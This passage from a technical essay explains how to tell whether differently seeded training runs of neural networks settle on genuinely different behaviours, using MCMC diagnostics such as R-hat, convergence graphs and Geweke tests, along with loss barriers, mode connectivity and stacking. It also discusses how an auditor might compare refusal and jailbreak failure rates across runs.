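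For audits, the most important exception is distribution shift, in which the inputs differ systematically from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and applied the noise correction to five test sets:

| Test set | Relation to the training images | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | same distribution | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | intended to match | 0.071 points |
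| ObjectNet | unusual settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | shifted, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 points |

The variance on sketches was 58 times the variance on ordinary validation images. Among 50 runs, a standard deviation of 0.257 points implies a typical gap of about 1.2 points between the best and the worst. That gap is real, but much smaller than the 66-point range in the BERT experiment. Distribution shift makes genuine differences between runs more likely, but knowing that a shift is present isn't enough to predict how large they will be. Jordan did not find out why the variance appears.

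A run's score on one shifted test set was a poor predictor of its score on the others. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were weakly related (R² = 0.14), probably because both contain sketches. For every other pair of the five test sets, R² was below 0.01. An auditor therefore has to test runs directly on the kind of input of interest, such as sketches, to learn how they differ on it.

### A speech model with six seeds

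Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model on 460 hours of LibriSpeech recordings. Across six seeds, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on clean held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on another corpus, Common Voice. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst result on Common Voice.

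To see whether the spread was noise, they expanded the Common Voice test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured the word error rate of the worst-served accent group divided by that of the best-served group. The larger test set narrowed the uncertainty interval for this ratio ninefold. If the spread across seeds were noise, it should have shrunk as well, but its standard deviation barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.22. The ratio was closely correlated with overall word error rate (0.94), so this check also supports a genuine spread in overall accuracy.

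The contrast between 0.04 and 8.57 somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the corpus, because the clean LibriSpeech recordings are also easy. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on those recordings, 4.7% on harder LibriSpeech recordings and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, though the change of corpus seems to explain more. A range also depends only on the two most extreme runs, but three seeds of an eight-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

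All six runs started from the same released weights, so the seed mainly affected the data order and dropout. Training from scratch might produce more variation, but more varied training data reduced it. In 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of data, changing the seed affected the fairness measures more than changing how strongly the model compressed the audio. With 960 hours from a broader mix of recordings, this was true in only 6 of 30. The result is good evidence that in-domain accuracy can hide large differences, but we should not expect the same 8.57 points from other training recipes.

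### Certified robustness with ten seeds

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a set size ε to an image can alter the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten on images of the surface of Mars, some with frost. They tried to certify each network on 100 test images. The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

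The accuracies match closely partly because Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold. That makes the comparison fair, but the ratio between the two standard deviations has little meaning as a result. A missing certificate also does not prove that an attack exists, because a proof may exist that the software did not find within its five-minute limit.

With 100 images, noise alone can produce a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the average share of images certified. This is about 5 percentage points when p is near one half.

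| Dataset and ε | Average certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Expected from noise | Correlation between two halves of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.99 |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 4.7 points | 0.42 |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 4.9 points | 0.73 |

The MNIST spread is clearly real. At ε = 0.0005, however, noise could account for almost the entire spread among the Mars networks. Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split test and concluded from the weaker Mars correlations that lucky seeds may not stay lucky on new data. Noise is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. At ε = 0.0009, the variance is 139, of which about 24 is noise, leaving 115. Each half of the test has only 50 images, so its noise variance is about 48, and the expected correlation is 115/(115 + 48), or 0.71. The observed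 value was 0.73. (Correlations based on ten networks are very rough, and the same calculation does less well at 0.0005.)

The 28.9-point spread also depends partly on the threshold used. As ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of certified MNIST images fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If networks trained from different seeds differed by only about 0.001 in the size of change they could withstand, their certified shares at a fixed ε would have roughly the spread that Le and Cao observed. A difference of about 14% in the change that networks can withstand can therefore look extreme when measured as a pass rate at one threshold. Recording the largest ε that each network can withstand would be more informative.

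### Choosing what to compare

An auditor should start with the behaviours that would matter after release and choose a measure for each before looking at the results. D'Amour and colleagues describe three useful kinds of test: separate scores for subgroups, scores on shifted data, and matched inputs that differ in one respect, such as the gender of a pronoun. For a chatbot, refusals are an obvious behaviour to measure, since Chang and colleagues found that identically trained language models can fail on different jailbreaks. If the auditor checks dozens of measures and reports only the one with the widest spread, that spread may be due to chance alone.

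The ratio of variation between training runs to variation within a run can depend on the measure used, even when the networks stay the same. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares 25 image generators trained with different seeds, scoring how closely their pictures resemble real ones. The standard deviation between training runs was 3.19 times that from generating new pictures with the same network. Replacing the network that extracts image features for the score raised the ratio to 4.82. These ratios correspond to R-hat values of about 3.3 and 4.9. Yet with the replacement network, the average scores of the best and worst generators differed by only about 3%.

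Next, the auditor has to separate measurement noise from differences between runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate small grid worlds, gives a formula that also suits language models if prompts replace its maps. When every network answers the same m prompts r times each, the variance between their average scores is

V = σ²_run + σ²_run×prompt/m + σ²_answer/(mr)

The term σ²_run is the variance in overall behaviour between training runs. The next term reflects that particular prompts are harder for some runs than for others, and the last reflects random variation when one network answers the same prompt repeatedly. Using more prompts shrinks the last two terms but not σ²_run. Prompts that are hard for every network do not add to V, because all the networks are tested on the same prompts.

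Suppose an auditor gives 100 prompts to each of six networks, collects one answer per prompt, and counts failures for two behaviours. The noise estimate is the average of p(1 − p)/100 over the networks, in squared percentage points:

| Behaviour | Failures in the six networks | Variance between networks | Expected from noise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous instructions | 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 16 | 21.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
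| Reveals private data | 8, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12 | 2.4 | 9.0 | none |

Both behaviours have an average failure rate of 10%. For dangerous instructions, the remainder of 12.4 implies that the true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Chance alone would produce this much variation in about 3% of such audits, so the evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. With 400 prompts, the noise would drop to 2.2 and the remainder would stay about the same. For private data, the counts show no sign of a difference between runs, though they could easily miss one of a point or two. This simple estimate tends to overstate the noise if some prompts are much harder than others. Jordan's formula avoids that by calculating the variance prompt by prompt.

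Repeated answers are useful because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model could get a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. Part of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generated its answers, not from training. Always choosing the most likely next word would remove this noise but test the model under conditions that most users never see. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise while keeping the usual conditions.

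Repeating a test on the same prompts cannot show how much the result depends on those prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this dependence data noise and gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. One model always answers 50 correctly and another always answers 52. Every repetition gives the same two scores, but a new set of questions could easily reverse the order. This matters if the auditor uses the prompts to measure a broader behaviour, but not if the auditor cares only about that fixed list.

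A standard deviation can still hide a split between runs that do well and runs that do badly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs split into two such groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies similar all-or-nothing differences in the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The auditor should therefore publish the score of every run, because if five runs score 10% and five score 90%, no run scores near the average of 50%.

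## Telling separate solutions from poor mixing

A list of every run's score lets a reader see whether the runs fall into groups. R-hat hides this, because it reduces all disagreement to one number. In the earlier example of four chains stuck at two peaks, R-hat was about 2.5. With the same variance inside each chain, two other sets of means give the same value, but computing R-hat on two chains at a time tells the three cases apart:

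| Chain means | R-hat, all four chains | R-hat, two chains at a time |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 for chains with the same mean, 3.0 for the rest |
| −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 2.5 | 1.0 among the last three, 3.4 between the first and any other |
| −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 2.5 | between 1.6 and 3.9 for every pair |

The first row looks like two modes. In the second row, one chain has either found its own mode or got stuck. In the third, no two chains agree, as happens when slow chains each cover a different part of one broad peak. Longer chains would probably fix the third case but not the first, where the analyst has to find out what the two modes are.

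### The convergence graph

Gu and colleagues use these pairwise values to build a diagnostic called the MCMC convergence graph. Each chain is a dot, and a line (an edge) connects two dots if R-hat for that pair is below a threshold, by default 1.05. Chains connected by edges, directly or through other chains, form a group. K is the number of groups with at least two chains, and I is the number of isolated chains, which have no edges.

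If K = 1 and I = 0, all the chains agree, either because they explored the whole target or because they all stayed in one mode and missed the rest. If K is 2 or more and I = 0, the chains have settled in separate modes, with at least two chains in each. If I is 1 or more, at least one chain agrees with no other. Such a chain may be the only one to have found its mode, or it may have failed to mix, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which. When most chains are isolated, poor mixing is the more likely explanation.

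One test used a model of how the body distributes and clears the painkiller remifentanil, in which a central compartment exchanges the drug with two outer ones. Ordinary R-hat was about 8 for the transfer rate into the first outer compartment, which would usually lead an analyst to look for a sampling fault. The graph showed two groups, of five and three chains, that each mixed well. The transfer rates into the first and second outer compartments were 0.214 and 0.015 per minute in the larger group, and 0.014 and 0.213 in the smaller one. The groups had swapped the compartments' labels, so they predicted the same drug concentrations. An analyst would have to compare the groups' estimates to see that the difference was harmless, because the graph only identified the groups.

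The number of chains affects how often isolated chains appear. Suppose that n chains each land in one of M equally likely modes. A given chain is isolated if the other n − 1 all miss its mode, so the expected number of isolated chains is

E[I] = n(1 − 1/M)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten chains and three modes, this is 10 × (2/3)⁹, or about 0.26. An analyst would therefore see an isolated chain in up to about a quarter of such studies, even if every chain mixed perfectly within its mode. Six chains would give 0.79, and twenty would give less than 0.01.

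Running more chains also raises the chance that at least one will fail to agree with any other. If each chain independently has a 2% risk of this, the chance is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten chains and 64% for fifty. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the analysis with different numbers of chains and different thresholds, and trusting K only if it stays the same. When there are many more chains than groups, they consider an isolated chain more likely to be noise than a new mode.

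That advice is risky for training runs, because solutions need not be equally likely. If a tenth of a recipe's runs reach some solution, a set of ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, contain exactly one example 39% of the time, and contain two or more, enough to form a group, only 26% of the time. When such a solution does appear, it is therefore more likely to appear in a single run than in a group.

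### Loss barriers

A pairwise R-hat needs the variance within each run, which a single finished network does not supply. Research on loss landscapes offers a pairwise measure that needs only the two networks and some data. Following earlier work by Entezari and colleagues, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, define the loss barrier between networks with weights θ_A and θ_B as

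B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The researcher mixes the two sets of weights in every proportion, measures the loss of each mixture, and records how far it rises above a straight line between the two original losses. Another version, which *BUMP* (2026) credits to Frankle and colleagues, subtracts the average of the two losses instead. The versions agree when both networks have the same loss. In the Helsinki landscape, the barrier between −1 and +1 is 64, the height of the ridge. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

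Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. The two-neuron network tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x) computes the same function with weights (1, 3) as with (3, 1). Halfway between them the weights are (2, 2), and the output at x = 1 is 1.93 instead of 1.76. If the original function fits the data perfectly, the squared error at x = 1 rises from zero to 0.03. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the weights identical and removes the barrier. A barrier measured without this matching step can therefore reflect real differences in function or arbitrary differences such as neuron order, and R-hat computed on weights has the same problem.

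### From curved paths to permutations

Researchers used to believe that runs with different initial weights ended in isolated valleys with high ridges between them, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found that simple curves of almost constant loss usually join such networks. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, use a quadratic curve of this kind:

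θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

The endpoints θ₁ and θ₂ are the two trained networks, which stay fixed. An optimizer adjusts a third set of weights, θ₁₂, to bend the curve between them until the loss is low along its whole length. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that the straight line between the same two networks often crosses a severe loss barrier.

The curves do not show that training would move from one network to the other. Finding a curve requires having both endpoints in advance, which an ordinary training run does not. A level path may also be hard to follow. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that curvature varies along low-loss paths, which creates "entropic" barriers. A noisy optimizer can be slow to enter a stretch where the low-loss region is narrow, even if the loss along the path does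 not rise. Two networks joined by such a path can therefore still be in separate modes for sampling purposes, because no feasible run would move between them.

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues took copies of a partly trained network, finished training them with different data orders and image augmentations, and tested whether the loss stayed low along the straight line between their final weights. It often did for networks that shared their early training, but usually did not for networks with different initial weights.

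To explain this, Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that almost all SGD solutions lie in one roughly convex valley once their neurons are put in matching order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) supported the conjecture and gave practical methods for finding that order. One method, weight matching, reorders network B's neurons layer by layer to bring its weights as close as possible to network A's. After this reordering, the barrier fell to zero for some image classifiers.

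The conjecture held best for very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes that ResNet-20, a common image classifier, needed about 32 times its usual width. It also found that sufficiently wide networks can have a low-loss straight path between them without reordering, as long as the researcher recalibrates how confident the mixed network's predictions are. The mixed network then acts like an ensemble of the original two. Averaging two good classifiers usually gives a good classifier even if they make different mistakes, so the low loss is not evidence that they learned the same function.

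### Transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back. With a common type of normalization, a researcher can rotate this vector and adjust the weights to compensate, so that every output stays the same. Two transformers may therefore differ by a rotation as well as by the order of their neurons.

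In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) included rotations in the alignment. They began with weight matching, then used gradient descent to adjust the alignment, reducing the loss of randomly chosen mixtures of the two networks near the midpoint. On small image transformers, this removed the barrier completely. When they allowed only reordering in the residual stream, a barrier of 0.45 remained on CIFAR-10. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to larger models by transforming both networks instead of one.

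| Networks | Study | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language model | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformer, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M language model | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B language model | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

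For a language model, a barrier of 0.18 multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 1.2 at the worst point on the path. Without alignment, the factor was more than 500.

The weight-matching column shows a barrier of 6.04 for Pythia-160M. An auditor who had tried only that method might have concluded that the two models were fundamentally different, but a better search lowered the barrier to 0.18. A barrier that remains after alignment may reflect a real difference or a poor search, and nobody can try every possible alignment. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, initialization or optimization might explain this.

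However, some barriers are real. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks the set of zero-loss weights can split into separate pieces, and that different optimizers can end up in different pieces with a barrier between them.

### Barriers that sort runs by strategy

Juneja and colleagues tested whether loss barriers correspond to differences in behaviour. They started with McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT networks, which scored similarly on MNLI but differently on HANS. They took the five that did best and the five that did worst on the HANS pairs with overlapping words, and measured the MNLI loss along straight lines between the networks' weights. The loss generally stayed low on lines within each group, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier.

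They grouped all the networks using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. Suppose the loss along a line goes from 1.0 down to 0.5, up to 0.9, down to 0.5 and back up to 1.0. The ordinary barrier is zero, because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.4, the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the middle.

The networks fell into two groups. Those in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group took account of sentence structure but tended to use another shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied any phrase that forms a grammatical unit within it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". Neither group was better in every way. Networks trained to recognize duplicate questions also formed groups, which differed in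 how they handled scrambled word order. When networks were trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, unusual runs were extremely rare.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the runs using only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, and they report that the training loss also works. An auditor could therefore detect that runs have split before anyone knows which test would expose the difference. In this case, results on HANS showed what the split meant. Without such a test, an auditor would know there were two groups but not whether the difference mattered.

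The evidence has some limits. The groups also differed somewhat in ordinary test performance, so a barrier might partly reflect how well a network had learned the task. The boundary between the groups was gradual, with networks near the edge of one group behaving a little more like those in the other. No reordering of the neurons within each attention head aligned the networks better than the existing order. This is plausible for networks that all started from the same pretrained weights, but the search did not include the rotations that later proved important in other transformers. McCoy and colleagues had measured the difference in behaviour directly, so that finding does not depend on the alignment search.

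Shared pretraining usually makes low barriers more likely. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the most important factor in linear connectivity between language models. However, the BERT groups show that shared pretraining does not guarantee low barriers.

### What a missing barrier shows

Lubana and colleagues studied the connection with behaviour more formally. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves their performance unaffected. A network that recognizes birds by shape should perform as well on a new background, while one that relies on the background should do worse. To produce networks with known mechanisms, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position gave away the correct label. They trained one network with the boxes, which it relied on, and another without them, so that it had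 to use the picture.

Lubana and colleagues found quadratic curves of low loss joining two networks that made their predictions in completely different ways. They found no straight path of low loss between the two, even after reordering the neurons to align the networks. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks after alignment, their mechanisms must differ. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

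Their fine-tuning experiments are relevant to safety training. They trained a network on images of which 60% had the box, then fine-tuned it with a small learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes. The network reached 75.8% accuracy on images without boxes, but it still relied on the box when one was present. Its accuracy fell to 17.5% when the boxes were in random positions. When they kept the box and replaced the picture with one from another class, the network gave the label that the box indicated 90.1% of the time. In similar experiments, networks fine-tuned with small or medium learning rates stayed linearly connected to the original network and kept its dependence on the box. A method that deliberately created a barrier during fine-tuning did much better, with 73.4% accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes.

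The converse of the conjecture does not hold. Lubana and colleagues point out that linear models can have different mechanisms and no barrier between them. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape, x₂ describes its background, and x₁ = x₂ = y throughout the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape, and (0, 1) only the background. Every weighted average of the two also fits the training data perfectly, so the barrier is zero. But for a familiar object on the wrong background, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts −1.

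Outputs can also change on the training data itself while the loss hardly moves. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, write the change in squared loss as

L(θ + w) − L(θ) = 2⟨e, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

where w is the change in the weights, e is the network's current errors and Δ is the resulting change in its outputs. Both terms are averages over the training examples. If the network fits the data perfectly, e is zero and the loss grows only with the square of the change, so shifting every output by 0.03 adds just 0.0009. If the network makes errors, the two terms can cancel. Take two examples with errors of 0.3 and 0. If a change in the weights turns these into 0 and 0.3, the first term is −0.09, the second is 0.09, and the loss stays the same although both outputs have changed.

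Researchers copied a partly trained small image classifier, continued training the copies with different data orders, and tested networks along the straight lines between the copies' final weights. Loss and classification error on the test images stayed stable along these lines, but the outputs varied more noticeably. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports a worse case, in which the training loss stayed low along a path between two ResNet-18 networks while the test loss rose.

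Finding no loss barrier between two runs is therefore weak evidence that they behave alike, for much the same reason that a good R-hat is weak evidence that chains have found every mode. Researchers can strengthen this evidence by measuring the loss on the inputs that matter. Lubana and colleagues did this with images whose boxes they had removed or moved, and found no path between their two kinds of network that kept the loss low on all of these images. But an auditor who already has such inputs can simply run both networks on them and compare the outputs.

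### Grouping runs by behaviour

The convergence graph can use this direct comparison in place of R-hat. Suppose an auditor trains ten networks, gives each the same 400 prompts, and draws an edge between two networks if their failure rates differ by less than 7 percentage points. That threshold is about twice the standard deviation of the difference expected from chance when both failure rates are near 35%. The standard deviation is smaller near 10%. If the rates are 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 34, 36 and 71%, the graph has a group of seven, a group of two and one isolated network.

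Grouping networks by failure rate alone can put together networks that fail on different prompts. A more careful auditor would count the prompts on which two networks give different verdicts, and compare this with the number on which one network gives different verdicts when it answers the same prompts twice. The second count measures ordinary randomness in the answers, so it corresponds to the variance within a chain.

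Groups of networks can be less clear-cut than groups of chains, because networks may vary continuously. Gu and colleagues prove that with enough draws, two chains share an edge only if they have explored the same mode, but the proof assumes that the modes are separate and that each chain stays in one. Ten networks with failure rates of 10%, 16%, 22% and so on up to 64% would form a single group under the 7-point rule, because each has an edge to the next, although the lowest and highest rates differ by 54 points. The auditor should therefore report the range within each group. If small changes in the threshold change the number of groups, the runs probably don't fall into distinct groups.

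An auditor testing several behaviours can draw a graph for each one. Gu and colleagues do this for separate parameters and then combine the graphs. The intersection keeps an edge only if two chains agree on every parameter, while the union keeps it if they agree on at least one. Two networks that agree on refusing dangerous requests but not on protecting private data would share an edge in the union but not in the intersection. The intersection breaks into more pieces as the number of behaviours grows, partly by chance. If each comparison wrongly reports a difference 2% of the time, two identical networks tested on 50 independent behaviours will lack an edge in the intersection 64% of the time.

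### Stacking, and why an auditor should report the groups

Statisticians also have a method for using chains that will never mix. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which combines the chains' predictions with weights chosen for predictive accuracy. The analyst runs many chains from widely spread starting points and checks that each one mixes well within its own region. If there are many chains, the analyst can use R-hat to sort them into groups. The weights w₁, …, w_K, which cannot be negative and add up to 1, are then the ones that maximize

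Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) is the probability that group k gives to data point i when that point is left out of the fit. An approximation avoids rerunning the chains for each point. Finally, the analyst adds chains until the score stops improving, although Yao and colleagues accept that this cannot rule out a mode that every chain missed.

Stacking weights can be very different from posterior weights because they are chosen to improve prediction, not to estimate the posterior. Suppose group A gives each of 60 data points a probability of 0.8 and each of the other 40 a probability of 0.1, and group B does the reverse. If the prior treats the groups equally, the posterior favours A by a factor of 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.63 and B 0.37, because each group predicts some points much better than the other does. Yao and colleagues fitted a model that allows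 only one centre to 100 points scattered around 10 and −10. Nearly all the posterior probability fell on the right-hand mode, but stacking gave that mode a weight of only 0.52 and predicted much better.

They also tried stacking 50 chains of a small neural network trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 2. The starting distribution determined whether the analyst saw many solutions or one. When the initial weights were widely spread, some chains ended in very poor solutions and made the equal-weight average worse. The stacked prediction was unaffected by them and beat even the best single chain. When all the initial weights were within 0.001 of zero, the 50 chains were practically identical, so reweighting them could not help.

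Stacking can give a weight near zero to a chain that predicts badly. This is sensible for someone who will use the combined forecast, but it doesn't suit an auditor, because the developer may release the network that received almost no weight. Stacking also cannot separate groups that predict the available data equally well. Yao and colleagues note that the best weights are then not unique, and they add a mild prior that pulls the weights towards equality. If two groups of language models do equally well on a benchmark and differ only in how they respond to jailbreaks, weights based on the benchmark contain no information about that difference.

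Averaging the networks' weights can be worse than averaging their predictions. The weight average of two BERT networks from different groups can lie on the loss barrier between them, where Juneja and colleagues found lower accuracy even on ordinary test examples. The auditor would then be testing a network that the training recipe never produces.

An auditor should report each group separately, with the number of runs in it, the range of their scores and the behaviour that sets them apart. In the example with ten networks, the report would say that seven failed on about 10% of prompts, two on about 35% and one on 71%. If the auditor drew the seeds as the developer would, the group sizes can also be used to estimate how often the recipe produces each kind of network. The auditor should test the network that failed on 71% again with new prompts, in case the first result was a fluke of the prompts.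 If it fails at a similar rate, the report should include it as a possible outcome of the recipe.

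## Whether a single run has settled

In the example with ten networks, the one that failed on 71% of prompts might have reached a separate solution, or its training might have stopped while its behaviour was still changing. Analysts have the same doubt about any single MCMC chain. Roy's (2019) review of convergence diagnostics names where to start and when to stop as the two critical questions, and notes that users often decide with empirical checks.

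### Checks on one chain

The simplest check is a trace plot, which shows a parameter's value at each step. During warmup the line drifts away from its starting point. Afterwards it should fluctuate around a steady level, with a roughly constant width. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) also suggests plotting the effective sample size against the number of steps, since it should grow in a nearly straight line after warmup. The book warns that a chain stuck in one region can still do well on this measure. The Helsinki chain that never left +1 would pass both checks.

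Geweke (1991), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Posterior Moments*, proposed a formal test. It compares the mean of an early segment A with the mean of a late segment B. By default, the software in *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) takes the first 10% and the last 50% of the chain. The statistic is

Z = (θ̄_A − θ̄_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

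where SE is the standard error of each mean. If both segments come from the same distribution, Z is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond about ±2 suggests that the early segment still belongs to the warmup.

The standard errors have to allow for correlation between draws. Suppose a chain has 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 1, and ten successive draws carry as much information as one independent draw. Segment A then has 100 effective draws and segment B has 500. If their means differ by 0.25, Z is 0.25/√(1/100 + 1/500), or about 2.3. An analyst who treated all the draws as independent would get a Z of about 7.2.

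The test can also set the length of the warmup. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) discards more and more of the early chain until the smallest p-value across the parameters reaches a threshold. With 20 independent parameters and a threshold of 0.05, this rule rejects a converged chain 64% of the time. It can also accept an unconverged chain, because each extension of the warmup gives the chain another chance to pass by luck.

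*Convergence Tests for Transdimensional Markov Chains in Geoscience Imaging* (2019) gives more detail by splitting the first half of a chain into as many as 100 intervals and testing each against the whole second half. In one example, large deviations continued until step 5,000 and smaller ones until step 9,000. The method assumes that the second half has already converged, so it does not detect the problem if the chain spent both halves in the same wrong place.

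SGD with a constant learning rate has a warmup too, which ends when the weights stop approaching the minimum and start to fluctuate around it. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) looks for this change in the inner product of successive gradients. Far from the minimum, successive gradients point the same way and the product is positive. Close to the minimum, a noisy step tends to overshoot and the next gradient points back, so the average product becomes slightly negative. For one weight with curvature a, step size h and noise variance s, the long-run average is

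−has/(2 − ha)

With h = 0.1 and a = s = 1, this is −0.053. A single product has a standard deviation of about 1.05, so even an average over 400 steps has a standard error about as large as its expected value. Li and Xie (2024), in *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, report that tests of this type often indicate convergence too early for this reason, even when the loss is quadratic.

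### What a flat loss curve shows

A loss curve is the trace plot that developers look at most. The network may still be changing when the curve is flat. A falling learning rate can flatten the curve by itself, and a network can change a great deal while its training loss stays near zero.

The clearest example is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns to generalize. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with 40 different seeds to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training loss dropped almost to zero early on, while the loss on held-out sums rose. Later the held-out loss fell sharply, thousands of epochs (passes through the data) sooner in some runs than in others. The training loss would probably have passed a Geweke test during the plateau. Held-out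 loss is not a safe guide either, because in grokking it shows little or no improvement for a while before it drops.

The weights gave some sign of what was happening. Hu and colleagues recorded 14 statistics of the weights during training, such as their overall size (the L2 norm) and their variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This model assumes that each run moves through a few unobserved states, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each state has its own typical values of the statistics. The result is a "training map", a diagram of the states and the routes runs took between them.

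In the addition task, the fastest runs went directly from the first state to the one with low loss, while slower runs passed through one or two others. Just after memorization, the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast route, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower ones. Hu and colleagues call a state a "detour" if some runs converge without visiting it and spending more time there is correlated with slower convergence. They measured this correlation across finished runs and did not use it to forecast the outcome of a run in progress.

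Weights are more useful here than for comparing separate runs, because successive checkpoints of one run normally keep their neurons in the same order, and the L2 norm does not depend on the order anyway. If the weights are still moving while the loss is flat, an auditor can treat the movement as a warning that the network's outputs might still be changing. It does not prove that they are, because weights can also move without affecting any output.

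Grokking shows that a plateau can precede a large change in behaviour, but not that this is common. Hu and colleagues greatly reduced the delay between memorization and generalization with small changes such as adding normalization layers. When they trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, all 40 runs followed the same path through the map. For an audit, it is safest to apply the early-and-late comparison to the behaviour of interest. A model whose refusal rate is still changing over the last tenth of training should not be considered settled just because its loss is flat.

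### Agreement that comes and goes

The loss of a single run also says little about whether it is approaching the same result as other runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this directly in Pythia language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using five seeds at each size. They gave the models the same text and compared the probabilities that two models, p and q, assigned to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

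KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

where the sum runs over all tokens s. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in held-out text, and found four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | predictions are still almost uniform |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | how frequent each token is |
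| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | how to use the preceding text |
| after 2,000 | falls slowly in larger models | how to use longer context |

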